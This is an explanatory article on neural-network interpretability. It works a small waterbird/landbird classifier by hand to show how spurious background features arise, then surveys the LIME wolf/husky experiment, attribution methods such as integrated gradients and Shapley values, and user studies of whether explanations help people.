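# Explaining a neural classifier: single decisions, patterns of error, and training

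## Three questions about one small classifier, worked by hand

A neural classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs, such as photographs, into classes. Programmers choose a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and collect examples that people have labelled. They then run a procedure that adjusts the weights until the formula's output mostly agrees with the labels, so nobody writes the sorting rules by hand. Modern image classifiers have millions of weights, and you can learn almost nothing from reading them about why a classifier labelled a particular chest X-ray healthy. The field that looks for such reasons is called interpretability or explainable AI.

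"Why" is ambiguous here. A radiologist who doubts one verdict wants to know what in the scan produced it. A hospital considering buying the system needs to know which patients it gets wrong, across many scans. The engineers who will train the next version need to know how the errors got into the weights. Each question involves something to be explained and the material used to explain it, which together make up a level of explanation.

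| Level | What needs explaining | What does the explaining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input | one decision | the parts of that one input |
| Group | a pattern of errors | properties that many inputs share |
| Training | the network's behaviour | the training data and the rule for changing the weights |

Philosophers of science call what needs explaining the explanandum and what explains it the explanans. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, sorts the field's methods by both. For example, methods that highlight the important pixels of a photograph explain a single output using the trained model and leave out the training procedure. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) observes that most interpretability research treats a trained model as static. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) object to this in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*. They grant that "why did a model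 do X on Y input" is a useful question for a company checking its product, but hold that a science of AI has to ask why the model developed the behaviour at all.

Explaining a large network requires different methods at each level. Most of these methods are approximate, and it is often hard to tell whether they have given the right answer. A classifier with five weights and ten training images avoids this difficulty because a reader can do all the calculations by hand.

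### Ten images and five weights

The task is to tell waterbirds (label +1) from landbirds (label −1). It is a small version of the Waterbirds benchmark, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*.

Five numbers, called cues, represent each image. Four describe parts of the bird's shape, such as the bill, neck, wings and feet. Each is +0.5 if that part looks like a waterbird's and −0.5 if it looks like a landbird's. The fifth describes the background and is +1.5 for water and −1.5 for land. The background cue is three times as large as any shape cue to reflect that a background fills much of a photograph and is easy to detect.

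The training set is the ten images that the procedure may use to adjust the weights: five waterbirds on water, four landbirds on land and one landbird on water. Shape matches the label in all ten, so it is a core feature, meaning that it determines the correct label. Background matches the label in nine but does not determine it, so it is a shortcut, or spurious feature.

The classifier multiplies each of the five cues by its weight and adds the products to get a raw score called the logit. A positive logit means "waterbird" and a negative one "landbird", and the formula $1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a logit $z$ into a probability that the bird is a waterbird. The classifier has no bias term, which would add a constant to every logit. Statisticians call this model logistic regression. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) points out that logistic regression is also a neural network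 with a single neuron and no activation function, the nonlinear function that larger networks apply between layers.

### One training step

All five weights start at zero, so every logit is zero and the classifier gives each image a probability of one half for each class.

In training, the logistic loss measures how bad this is. For an image with label $y$ and logit $z$, it is $\ln(1+e^{-yz})$. The loss is close to zero when the logit is large and has the right sign, and it grows steadily as the logit moves in the wrong direction. At the start every image has a loss of $\ln 2$, about 0.693. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per weight. Each slope is how fast the average loss would rise if that weight went up a little. A training step changes the weights to reduce the loss, and the formula for the change is called the update rule. The best-known update rule, gradient descent, subtracts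 from each weight its slope times a fixed number, the learning rate. Here the learning rate is 1 and the step uses all ten images, the full batch.

For the logistic loss, each image's contribution to the change in a weight is label × cue × the probability the classifier currently gives to the wrong label. The weight changes by the average of these contributions. At the start, the wrong-label probability is 0.5 for every image.

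- For a shape weight, label × cue is 0.5 in all ten images, so the average pull is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.
- For the background weight, label × cue is +1.5 in nine images and −1.5 in one. The average is 1.2, and half of that is 0.6.

After one step, each shape weight is 0.25 and the background weight is 0.6. The average loss has dropped from 0.693 to 0.290, so training is going well by that measure.

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, analysed almost exactly this case, in which a core feature always predicts the label and a two-valued background agrees with the label with probability $p$. They trace the classifier's reliance on the background to the start of gradient descent, when all images still have about the same loss and so carry equal weight in the gradient. The background component of the gradient then has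 size $(2p-1)$ times the background cue. With $p=0.9$ and a cue of 1.5, this gives the 1.2 above. The classifier comes to use the background even though shape alone would label every training image correctly.

### The input level: why did this waterbird come out as a landbird?

Take a new image, a waterbird on land. Its four shape cues are +0.5 each and its background cue is −1.5.

The shape contributes 4 × 0.25 × 0.5 = +0.5 to the logit. The background contributes 0.6 × (−1.5) = −0.9. The logit is −0.4, so the classifier labels the bird a landbird, with a probability of about 60%.

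The two contributions are an attribution, a set of numbers that divides a prediction among its sources, here the features of the input. For a real photograph, an attribution over the pixels would make a heatmap. We can check an attribution with a counterfactual test, by changing the image and seeing whether the logit moves as the attribution implies. Replacing the land with water changes the background's contribution from −0.9 to +0.9 and raises the logit to +1.4. Blanking out the background, by setting its cue to zero, gives a logit of +0.5. The classifier gets the bird right in both cases, so the land behind the bird caused the mistake.

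Because this classifier only adds terms together, its attribution is bound to pass. In networks with nonlinear steps, the effect of one pixel depends on the others, and dividing up a prediction requires formulas that involve a choice. This classifier is also small enough that a full trace of its computation contains only five products and fits on one line. According to *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a full trace of a network's computation on an input always explains the output in a trivial sense, but is seldom concise or illuminating.

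So the background outweighed the shape in this image, but we can't tell from the two numbers whether that happens in many images or only in this one. Someone who checked a waterbird on water would find +0.5 from shape and +0.9 from background. The answer would be correct and both contributions would point the right way, so they might well be reassured and stop there. Someone who had all five weights could work out the classifier's behaviour on every possible image. Räz makes the general point that a complete description of a predictor contains the answer to every particular question about it, but he adds that nobody can take in such a description of a complex predictor.

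At this level, we take the weights as given. Studying the waterbird can't tell us why the background weight is 0.6 and the shape weights are only 0.25.

### The group level: which images does it get wrong?

To find out how a classifier does in general, people run it on a test set of labelled images not used in training. In this example, the test set can contain only four kinds of image. The classifier correctly classifies every image whose background matches its bird (waterbirds on water and landbirds on land), giving each a logit of size 1.4 with the correct sign. It misclassifies all waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, giving each a logit of size 0.4 with the wrong sign.

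The classifier's average accuracy is 90% on a test set with the same mix as the training set, nine matches to one mismatch. Its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever predefined group it handles worst, is 0%. With the same five weights, average accuracy would be 50% on a test set with equal numbers of matches and mismatches, so the 90% depends on the mix of images as much as on the classifier.

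Sagawa and colleagues measured this gap in real networks. They cut birds out of photographs using hand-made outlines and pasted them onto other photographs of oceans, lakes and forests, placing 95% of the training birds of each kind on the matching background. The training set has 4,795 images, and its smallest group, waterbirds on land, has 56. After ordinary training, a ResNet-50, a standard image network with fifty layers, reached 97.3% average accuracy, with each group weighted by its share of the training set, but 60.0% accuracy in the worst group.

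A comparison table in *$A^2$* (2026) lists the same network with the same average of 97.3%, but 72.6% for the worst group, so the average alone does not distinguish the two results. The table also includes results with a much smaller gap. A ResNet-50 trained with Group DRO, which minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss, reaches 91.4% in the worst group and 93.5% on average, but this method needs a group label for every training image. A much larger network, DINOv2 ViT-G, reaches 94.9% in the worst group and 98.0% on average when given only the central part of each picture, although a note to the table attributes this partly to the birds being near the centre of the pictures in this dataset.

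Someone has to define the groups before anyone can measure accuracy on the worst one. Suppose an auditor of the ten-image classifier sorted the training images by species. The classifier would get five out of five waterbirds right and four out of five landbirds, which looks like a mild weakness with landbirds. Only an auditor who already suspected the background would group the images in a way that shows the split between 100% and 0%.

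Showing that the classifier fails on mismatches also doesn't show that the background causes the failures. In the example, the groups differ in nothing else, so we can safely infer that it does. In real photographs, birds in unusual places may also be smaller, blurrier or further away, and we can't separate these causes using a table of accuracies. We can by swapping land for water in a single image, which is one reason to examine both single decisions and patterns of error.

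### The training level: where did the 0.6 come from?

After one step, the weights are a sum of ten contributions, one from each training image. The logit of the waterbird on land is therefore also a sum of ten parts, each from one training image.

We calculate a training image's contribution by multiplying each of its five cues by the matching cue of the waterbird on land and adding the products. We then multiply that sum by the sign of the training image's label, by 0.5 (the wrong-label probability), and by 1/10 (for the averaging).

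- A training image with a matching background agrees with the waterbird on land in shape, once the label's sign is taken out, and disagrees in background. That gives 4 × 0.25 − 2.25 = −1.25, and after scaling −0.0625.
- The landbird on water gives 4 × 0.25 + 2.25 = 3.25, and after scaling +0.1625.

Nine times −0.0625 is −0.5625, and adding 0.1625 gives −0.4, the logit from before. The only training image that helped the classifier recognise this waterbird is the landbird on water, while the five real waterbirds all hurt. The landbird helped because it is the only image of the ten from which the classifier could tell shape and background apart.

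Dividing a prediction among training examples is called training data attribution. Products of this kind, between the gradient of a training example and the gradient of a test example, are one of its standard tools. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe TracIn, a method that adds up these products over the course of training. They argue that attribution to input features, to training data and to internal parts of a network uses the same underlying techniques and differs mainly in what gets the credit. The example partly supports this, since attribution to inputs splits the −0.4 into +0.5 and −0.9, and attribution to training examples splits it into nine contributions of −0.0625 and one of +0.1625.

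We can also use these numbers to predict the effect of removing images. Removing one matching image would leave the logit at −0.3375, and the classification would still be wrong. Seven of the nine would have to be removed to change the sign, so no single image is responsible for the mistake.

We can calculate the effect of removing the landbird on water in two ways. Subtracting its +0.1625 leaves −0.5625. Retraining from scratch on the other nine images gives −0.625, because the average now runs over nine pulls instead of ten. Both figures are correct. Biderman and colleagues distinguish between estimating the result of retraining on changed data and measuring what each example contributed to the actual run, and they note that the literature often confuses the two. The difference here is small and doesn't change the sign, but it appears even with ten images and one step.

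At this level, the explanation has to include the update rule as well as the data. With the same ten images, starting weights and number of steps, a different rule can change the classification. One such rule uses only the sign of each slope, not its size, and moves every weight by 0.25 in the direction that lowers the loss. For all five weights that direction is up, so each becomes 0.25. Shape still contributes +0.5 to the logit for the waterbird on land, and the background contributes 0.25 × (−1.5) = −0.375. The logit is therefore +0.125, and the classifier gets the bird right.

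This result does not depend on the step sizes. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ puts the logit at $-0.4\eta$, and one sign step of size $s$ puts it at $+0.5s$, so the first is wrong and the second right for any positive $\eta$ and $s$. The result does depend on how the image is encoded. The sign rule succeeds because the shape is spread over four cues, which together outweigh one background cue when all weights are equal. With two shape cues instead of four, the same rule would give $-0.5s$ and fail, so it does not inherently favour core features. Practical update rules such as Adam and Muon also rescale the gradient, and the same caution applies to claims about what they favour.

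At the training level, we can explain why the weights came out as they did and what weights other data or another update rule would have produced. This does not replace the other two levels. The ten parts of the logit concern one test image, and somebody first has to choose that image as worth explaining, either because a user complained or because a test by groups turned it up.

### What happens if training continues

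Everything so far describes the classifier after one gradient step. If we repeat the step, recomputing the pulls each time, we get the following results for the waterbird on land.

| Step | From shape | From background | Logit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +0.500 | −0.900 | −0.400 |
| 2 | +0.738 | −1.166 | −0.428 |
| 3 | +0.915 | −1.292 | −0.377 |
| 4 | +1.064 | −1.359 | −0.296 |
| 5 | +1.194 | −1.395 | −0.201 |
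| 6 | +1.312 | −1.413 | −0.101 |
| 7 | +1.420 | −1.419 | +0.001 |
| 8 | +1.520 | −1.419 | +0.101 |

The second step pushes the logit slightly further below zero. After that the logit rises, is just above zero at the seventh step (+0.0007) and is clearly positive at the eighth. From then on the classifier labels all four kinds of image correctly.

This happens because an image's pull depends on the probability the classifier gives to the wrong label. As the classifier becomes confident and correct on a matching image, that image's pull weakens. By the start of the eighth step, its wrong-label probability has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.055. The landbird on water is still on the borderline and pulls as hard as it did at the beginning. Over eight steps, each matching image has moved the logit of the waterbird on land by −0.149, for a total of −1.344 across the nine, and the one mismatching image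 has moved it by +1.445. An attribution to training data therefore always applies to a particular run stopped at a particular point.

At the eighth step, average and worst-group accuracy are both 100%, so the problem is no longer visible at the group level, but it is still visible at the input level. The background lowers this bird's logit by 1.419, more than it did after one step, and the classification is correct only because the shape contributes more. If one of the four shape cues were hidden, for example by a branch in front of the bird's feet, the shape would contribute only 1.140. The logit would fall to −0.28 and the classifier would repeat its old mistake, although it would classify the same partly hidden bird correctly on water. A classifier can therefore rely on a shortcut for a long time without making any errors on a test set.

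Will more training remove the dependence? In one sense it will, but only in the limit. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved that when a linear rule can separate the classes, gradient descent on the logistic loss approaches the direction of the max-margin classifier, which keeps the nearest training example as far as possible from the boundary between the classes. For the ten images, that classifier puts no weight on the background. But the approach is extremely slow. Nagarajan and colleagues showed that the background's contribution relative to the core feature's shrinks only in proportion to $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is the training time, and shrinks more slowly the stronger the correlation was.

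In the ten-image case, the background weight stops changing when the pull of the nine matching images balances the pull of the one mismatch. When the shape's contribution is large, this happens at a background contribution $B$ where $9e^{-B}=e^{B}$, so $B=\ln 3$, or about 1.10. The shape's contribution grows without limit, so the background's share of the sum tends to zero, although the background still contributes about 1.10.

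Nagarajan and colleagues tested whether frequency alone has the same effect in larger networks. They trained ResNets on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a coloured line added as the shortcut. In one version of the data, the line agreed with the label half the time. In the other, they duplicated the agreeing images until these outnumbered the rest ten to one. The network trained on the second version relied more on the line, although the duplication added no new images.

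There is now also a theorem for a small nonlinear network, in LaBonte and Muthukumar's *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026). The core feature is harder to learn than the shortcut: the label depends on whether two inputs have the same sign, so neither input alone helps predict it. A third input, the shortcut, agrees with the label most of the time. They train a network with two layers of weights by stochastic gradient descent, which uses a random batch of examples at each step. The network learns the shortcut first and exponentially fast. By the end of the run they analyse, accuracy tends to 1 on matching examples and to 0 on mismatching examples as the number of inputs grows, the same split that the bird classifier shows after one step. Their proof requires the share of mismatching examples to shrink as the number of inputs grows, which is a severe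 condition. For a constant share they have only preliminary evidence, which resembles the table above in that the network eventually learns the core feature and does not forget the shortcut.

The order seems to be the same on Waterbirds. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) tracked the logits of landbirds on land during training and found that the part due to the background settled much sooner than the part due to the bird. The stopping time also matters a great deal on this dataset. After a single pass through the training images, the ResNet-50 of Sagawa and colleagues had 93.8% average accuracy and 6.7% in the worst group, against 97.3% and 60.0% after 300 passes. Longer training also improved worst-group accuracy in their dataset of celebrity faces, from 25.0% to 41.1%, but it made no real difference in a task about pairs of sentences (66.0%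 and 65.7%).

After 300 passes the network labelled every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, but its accuracy on new images from its worst group was only 60.0%. That cannot happen in the ten-image example, because all waterbirds on land there have the same five cues, so a classifier that gets one right gets them all right. Real photographs differ from one another in thousands of ways, and a large network can fit 56 exceptions without learning what they have in common.

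## Explaining one photograph: the wolf and husky classifier

Unlike the bird classifier, a modern image network has no single weight for the background. It takes in a photograph as more than a hundred thousand pixel values and combines them over many layers, so explaining one decision means estimating how each part of the photograph affected the output.

Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) proposed an early way to explain single decisions by any classifier in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*. Researchers at the time mostly ranked features by their usefulness over a whole dataset, and Baehrens and colleagues considered decision trees the only classifiers that explained single decisions. Their explanation is the gradient of the class probability with respect to the input. It has one slope for each input feature, and the weights stay fixed, unlike with the gradient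 used in training.

They tried this on 150 iris flowers, each described by four measurements, with a classifier that separates *Iris versicolor* from two other species. The classifier gave only labels, so they fitted a smooth approximation to it and took the approximation's gradients. They found that the other two species differ from *versicolor* in opposite directions, with *Iris setosa* having a smaller petal area and *Iris virginica* a larger one. These differences could cancel out in a single explanation covering all the flowers.

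Two 2013 papers applied similar ideas to image networks. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* used gradients to map the areas of an image that count towards a given class. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* covered up parts of an image to find which ones the classifier's output depended on.

### Twenty photographs and 27 students

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) describe the best-known experiment on such explanations. They deliberately trained a flawed classifier to see whether people would notice the flaw. They chose 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They then trained a logistic regression, the same kind of model as the bird classifier, on features taken from an early stage of Inception, an image network that Google had already trained. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted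 "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

The subjects were 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first looked at ten photographs with the classifier's answers and no explanations. Eight answers were right, and the two mistakes were a wolf without snow, labelled husky, and a husky on snow, labelled wolf. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same ten photographs with explanations and answered the same questions. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had named snow or the background.

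| | Before explanations | After explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the design leaves some doubt about its cause. Every student saw the photographs without explanations first, so part of the gain may come from looking a second time, or from taking the repeated questions as a hint that something was wrong. The study also had no good classifier for comparison, so an explanation method that made people suspicious of every classifier would also have lowered trust.

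### How LIME produces an explanation

The explanations came from LIME ("local interpretable model-agnostic explanations"), a method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in the same paper. It needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works on any classifier. For a photograph, it has five steps.

1. A standard algorithm divides the photograph into segments, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. A list of ones and zeros records which segments are visible, and for the original photograph it is all ones.
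2. LIME makes many altered copies. For each, it picks at random how many segments to keep and which ones, and paints the others grey.
3. The classifier processes every copy, and LIME records the probability of "wolf".
4. Each copy gets a weight according to its closeness to the original. If $D(x,z)$ is the distance between the original $x$ and the copy $z$, the weight is $\pi_x(z)=\exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where the user sets the width $\sigma$.
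5. LIME fits a linear model that predicts the recorded probabilities from the lists of ones and zeros. To keep it short, LIME first selects at most $K$ segments with the lasso, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to zero, and then fits the coefficients of those by least squares.

The coefficients are the explanation. A large positive one means that, among pictures close to this photograph, showing that segment tends to raise the probability of "wolf". In symbols, LIME looks for

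$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\ \mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g),\qquad \mathcal{L}=\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2 .$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $G$ is the set of linear models, and $z'$ is the list of ones and zeros for the copy $z$. The term $\Omega(g)$ penalizes complexity and is infinite if the model uses more than $K$ segments. Selecting segments by lasso only approximates the minimum, because finding it exactly would take too long. Even so, explaining one Inception prediction took Ribeiro and colleagues about ten minutes.

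"Why Should I Trust You?" describes two limits of its method. Hiding segments cannot explain a classifier that labels a photograph "retro" because of its sepia tone, since the tone is in every segment. And if the classifier is strongly nonlinear even close to the photograph, no short linear model will fit it, although the size of the error on the altered copies is a partial indication of this problem.

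The display can also hide evidence against the class. For images, Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing only the segments with positive coefficients. *CoAX* (2026), a study of how people read explanations of tabular data, treats signed scores and scores with the negative ones set to zero as different kinds of explanation, calling the first attributions and the second "feature importance". In the bird example, an importance display for "landbird" would show the land and omit the four parts of the bird that counted against that class.

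### Four formulas, four answers

LIME is one of many ways to divide a score among features. Four simpler formulas help show how these methods differ. Let $f(x)$ be the score for an input $x$ with $n$ features. All the formulas except the first need a baseline $x'$, an input that represents the absence of information, such as a black image.

The **plain gradient** is the slope of the score at the input:

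$$\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

**Removal** sets one feature to its baseline value, leaves the others alone and records the drop. With $x_{\setminus i}$ for the altered input, it is

$$f(x)-f(x_{\setminus i}).$$

**Integrated gradients**, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, follows a straight line from the baseline to the input and accumulates the gradient on the way:

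$$(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

The **Shapley value** comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it together. Write $v(S)$ for the score when the features in the set $S$ have their actual values and all others have baseline values. Feature $i$ then receives

$$\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr],$$

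where $N$ is the set of all features. This is the average change in the score when feature $i$ switches from its baseline value to its actual one, taken over every order in which the features could switch.

Take the score $f=x_1x_2^2$ at the input $(1,1)$ with baseline $(0,0)$. The score rises from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input.

- The gradient is $(x_2^2,\ 2x_1x_2)$, which is $(1,2)$ at the input.
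- Setting either feature to zero makes the product zero, so removal gives $(1,1)$.
- On the straight line both features equal $\alpha$, so the slopes are $\alpha^2$ and $2\alpha^2$. Integrated from 0 to 1, they give $(1/3,\ 2/3)$.
- For Shapley values there are two orders. Whichever feature switches first changes nothing, because the other is still zero, and the second takes the score from 0 to 1. Each feature comes second in one of the two orders, so each gets $1/2$.

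| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum | Question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 1 | 2 | 3 | How fast does the score change if this feature moves slightly from where it is? |
| Removal | 1 | 1 | 2 | How far does the score fall if only this feature goes back to its baseline value? |
| Integrated gradients | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | If all features rise from the baseline together, how much of the change comes through this one? |
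| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | If features switch on one at a time in random order, what does this one add on average? |

All four results are correct. Raising $x_2$ from 1 to 1.01 changes the score about twice as much as raising $x_1$ by the same amount, and removing either one reduces the score to zero.

Only the last two methods produce attributions that sum to the change in output, $f(x)-f(x')$, a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. A claim that snow accounts for 60% of a score needs this property, because the shares have to add up to the whole. Removal lacks it here because $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both necessary, so the full loss is counted twice, once for each feature.

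The gradient can also miss a feature that accounts for the whole score. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a score that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the slope is zero, so the gradient gives $x$ no credit, even though $x$ is the only feature. Highly confident predictions often lie on such a flat stretch. Integrated gradients gives $x$ its full credit of 1, because the line from the baseline passes through the range where the score rises.

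Integrated gradients and Shapley values differ because they evaluate the score at different points. The Shapley calculation uses only the four inputs in which each feature is fully on or fully off. At those inputs $x_1x_2^2$ and $x_1x_2$ are equal, so the exponent doesn't affect the result. It does affect integrated gradients, which uses the points in between. Sundararajan and colleagues describe both methods in terms of paths from the baseline to the input. Their method, integrated gradients, follows the straight path, while the Shapley value averages over all paths that change one feature at a time. In their example of $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at the input $(1,3)$ with baseline $(0,0)$, integrated gradients assigns all the credit to $x_1$, and the Shapley value splits it equally. They call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either.

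Uniqueness theorems have not settled the choice. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties: they sum to the output, they give nothing to absent features, and a feature's share never falls if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination. Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that the straight path is the only single path that always treats interchangeable features alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report counterexamples that others have since found to the original uniqueness claims, and give new sets of conditions that do single out the method. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) considers other paths,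 which keep completeness but may not treat interchangeable features alike. Someone who wants particular properties can use these results to find the matching formula, but still has to decide which properties their question calls for.

LIME can give more than one of these answers, depending on its settings. Suppose a photograph has two segments and the classifier's score is 1 if both are visible and 0 otherwise, as $x_1x_2^2$ is at its four on-or-off inputs. LIME queries each of the four combinations once, with no limit on the number of segments. Let $w$ be the weight of a copy with one segment hidden. The copy with both hidden is at twice the squared distance, so its weight is $w^2$. Least squares then gives each segment the coefficient $1/(1+w)$. With a very wide kernel, $w$ is close to 1 and the coefficient is close to $1/2$, the Shapley value. With a very narrow kernel, $w$ is close to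 0 and the coefficient approaches 1, the removal effect. The user sets the kernel's width through $\sigma$, often without knowing that this moves the coefficient between the two.

With the wide kernel the fitted model also misses its target, predicting $3/4$ for the original photograph instead of 1. Lundberg and Lee trace such failures to LIME's rule-of-thumb choices of weights. They derived weights that make the same kind of regression return exact Shapley values. For a copy with $k$ of $M$ segments visible the weight is

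$$\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{k}\,k\,(M-k)},$$

which is infinite for the untouched photograph and for the fully hidden one, so the fit has to be exact at both. They called this Kernel SHAP, and it is one of several ways they proposed to estimate what they named SHAP values.

### What counts as absent

The choice of baseline can determine the result. All three formulas that use a baseline give zero to a feature whose actual value equals its baseline value. If the baseline for the wolf classifier were a white image, perfectly white snow would get an attribution of zero, even though snow is what the classifier responds to. LIME would have the same problem if it painted hidden segments white instead of grey, because white segments look much like snow.

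Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that carries no signal and scores near zero, and they use a black image for object recognition. Their advice would probably rule out a white image here, since this classifier treats a light background as a sign of a wolf. They add that an image of pure noise would also qualify, so several baselines can meet their criteria.

SHAP values replace the fixed baseline with an average. A missing feature takes the values expected given the features that are present or, as a simpler approximation, its average in the data. In the bird classifier's training set, the background cue averages +0.3, because six of the ten images have water. With the simpler approximation, the background's SHAP value for the waterbird on land is 0.6 × (−1.5 − 0.3) = −1.08, compared with −0.9 for the baseline of zero. The shape still contributes +0.5, because each shape cue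 averages zero. The sum starts from the average logit of the training images, +0.18, and 0.18 + 0.5 − 1.08 is again −0.4. So even an additive classifier has more than one valid attribution, depending on whether the image's background is compared with a blank one or a typical one.

Computing exact Shapley values for $n$ features requires scoring all $2^n$ subsets, which is impossible for even a tiny image of 10,000 pixels. In practice, people sample subsets or use segments instead of pixels as features. Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed between 20 and 300 gradient evaluations for integrated gradients. They also suspect that methods which mix parts of the input with parts of the baseline produce images unlike any in the training data, on which the network's outputs may mean little.

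### "Why wolf?" and two neighbouring questions

A person who asks why the classifier labeled the photograph "wolf" may want any of three explanations, and a heatmap may provide a different one than the one they wanted.

The question "why wolf?" is about what raised the wolf score above its baseline, while "why wolf rather than husky?" is about what raised it above the husky score. For the 2016 classifier these amount to the same question, because it has two classes and a single logit, so anything that favours one class counts equally against the other. The two questions can have different answers in a network with a separate score for each of many classes. Suppose the animal's fur adds 3 to the wolf score and 3 to the husky score, and the snow adds 1 to the wolf score alone. Then the fur is most of the answer to "why wolf?", but the answer to "why wolf rather than husky?" is entirely the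 snow. For integrated gradients and Shapley values, the contrastive attribution is the attribution for one score minus the attribution for the other.

LIME explains each class separately, so users have to compare the explanations themselves. Ribeiro and colleagues show a picture with an acoustic guitar that Inception labelled "electric guitar" with probability 0.32, ahead of "acoustic guitar" with 0.24. They attribute the mistake to the fretboard, but acoustic guitars also have fretboards. To explain the mistake, one would need to know that the fretboard raised the score for "electric guitar" more than the score for "acoustic guitar".

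The answer to "What would change the answer?" is a different input. The logit of the waterbird on land is −0.4 and the background weight is 0.6, so the background cue has to rise by a little over 0.67, from −1.5 to about −0.83. Some water at the edge of the picture might be enough. If one shape cue changed instead, it would have to rise by 1.6, to a value that no bird in the example has.

The gradient gives a first hint. Baehrens and colleagues note that in a two-class problem, its negative points to the changes that would raise the probability of the other class. This holds only for small steps, and in image networks a tiny, carefully designed change to the pixels can flip the answer without making any visible difference. A zoologist would learn nothing from such a change, even though it technically answers the question, so a useful counterfactual image also has to look like a photograph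 someone could have taken.

### Do the explanations help people?

One way to test whether people understand how a classifier decides is to ask them to predict its answers. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) used this test to repeat the wolf and husky experiment with 242 people, with a separate group for each condition. Participants studied five photographs with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new ones without any explanation in view. They did this three times. Half the answers they saw were wrong, so being able to tell wolves from huskies did not help. One group studied heatmaps unrelated to the classifier, to check whether any coloured overlay would make people pay more attention. Colin and colleagues point out that the 2016 study had no such control.

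In the last round, people without explanations predicted 62.9% of the answers correctly, and people with the unrelated heatmaps 61.4%. People did best with Grad-CAM, a method that produces coarse heatmaps from a late layer of the network, at 84.1%. The removal method, which covers parts of the image, reached 78.1%, the plain gradient 73.3% and integrated gradients 73.2%. Over all three rounds, only Grad-CAM, removal and a smoothed version of the gradient were reliably better than no explanation. The study did not include LIME, but the main finding of 2016 that explanations can help people notice that a classifier relies on snow holds up.

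None of the six methods helped in a harder case, where the classifier was a standard network that confused kit foxes with red foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that a heatmap shows where the network's evidence is but not what it is. Snow is easy to identify once highlighted, but a highlighted ear might matter for its length, colour or outline, and the two foxes have similar ears. Consistent with this, they found across their three datasets that the methods helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike.

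A more recent study, *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), separates the quality of an explanation from people's ability to use it. The researchers showed 200 people wavy curves with a highlighted stretch. A simulated AI labelled a curve A if a certain stretch contained a peak and B if it contained a valley. Similar peaks and valleys elsewhere made that stretch hard to find unaided. The highlighting covered all of that stretch for one group and 85%, 70% or 55% of it for the others. After 20 practice curves with feedback, everyone predicted the AI's labels for 20 more, with the highlighting still visible.

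| Overlap with the right stretch | Correct predictions | Named the rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50%. The highlighting was close to useless at 70% overlap and below, and the results were too uncertain to tell whether 100% and 85% differed. The top row is more troubling. Even with perfect explanations and a simple rule, some people predicted very well and others hardly better than chance, and 31 of the 51 named a wrong rule. People's ratings of the explanations tracked their prediction accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct, so users' satisfaction is weak evidence that a heatmap has informed them. The study used no trained network, and its curves were deliberately meaningless, so people may do better with photographs, where they can recognise what the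 heatmap marks.

Ribeiro and colleagues also used explanations to correct a text classifier. The classifier, which sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism", scored 94.0% on posts from the same collection but only 57.3% on web pages about religion, because it relied on features such as header words. Crowd workers with no training in machine learning looked at explanations of ten posts at a time and struck out the words that seemed irrelevant. After three rounds and just under 11 minutes of work, the retrained classifier did much better on the web pages, which the workers had never seen.

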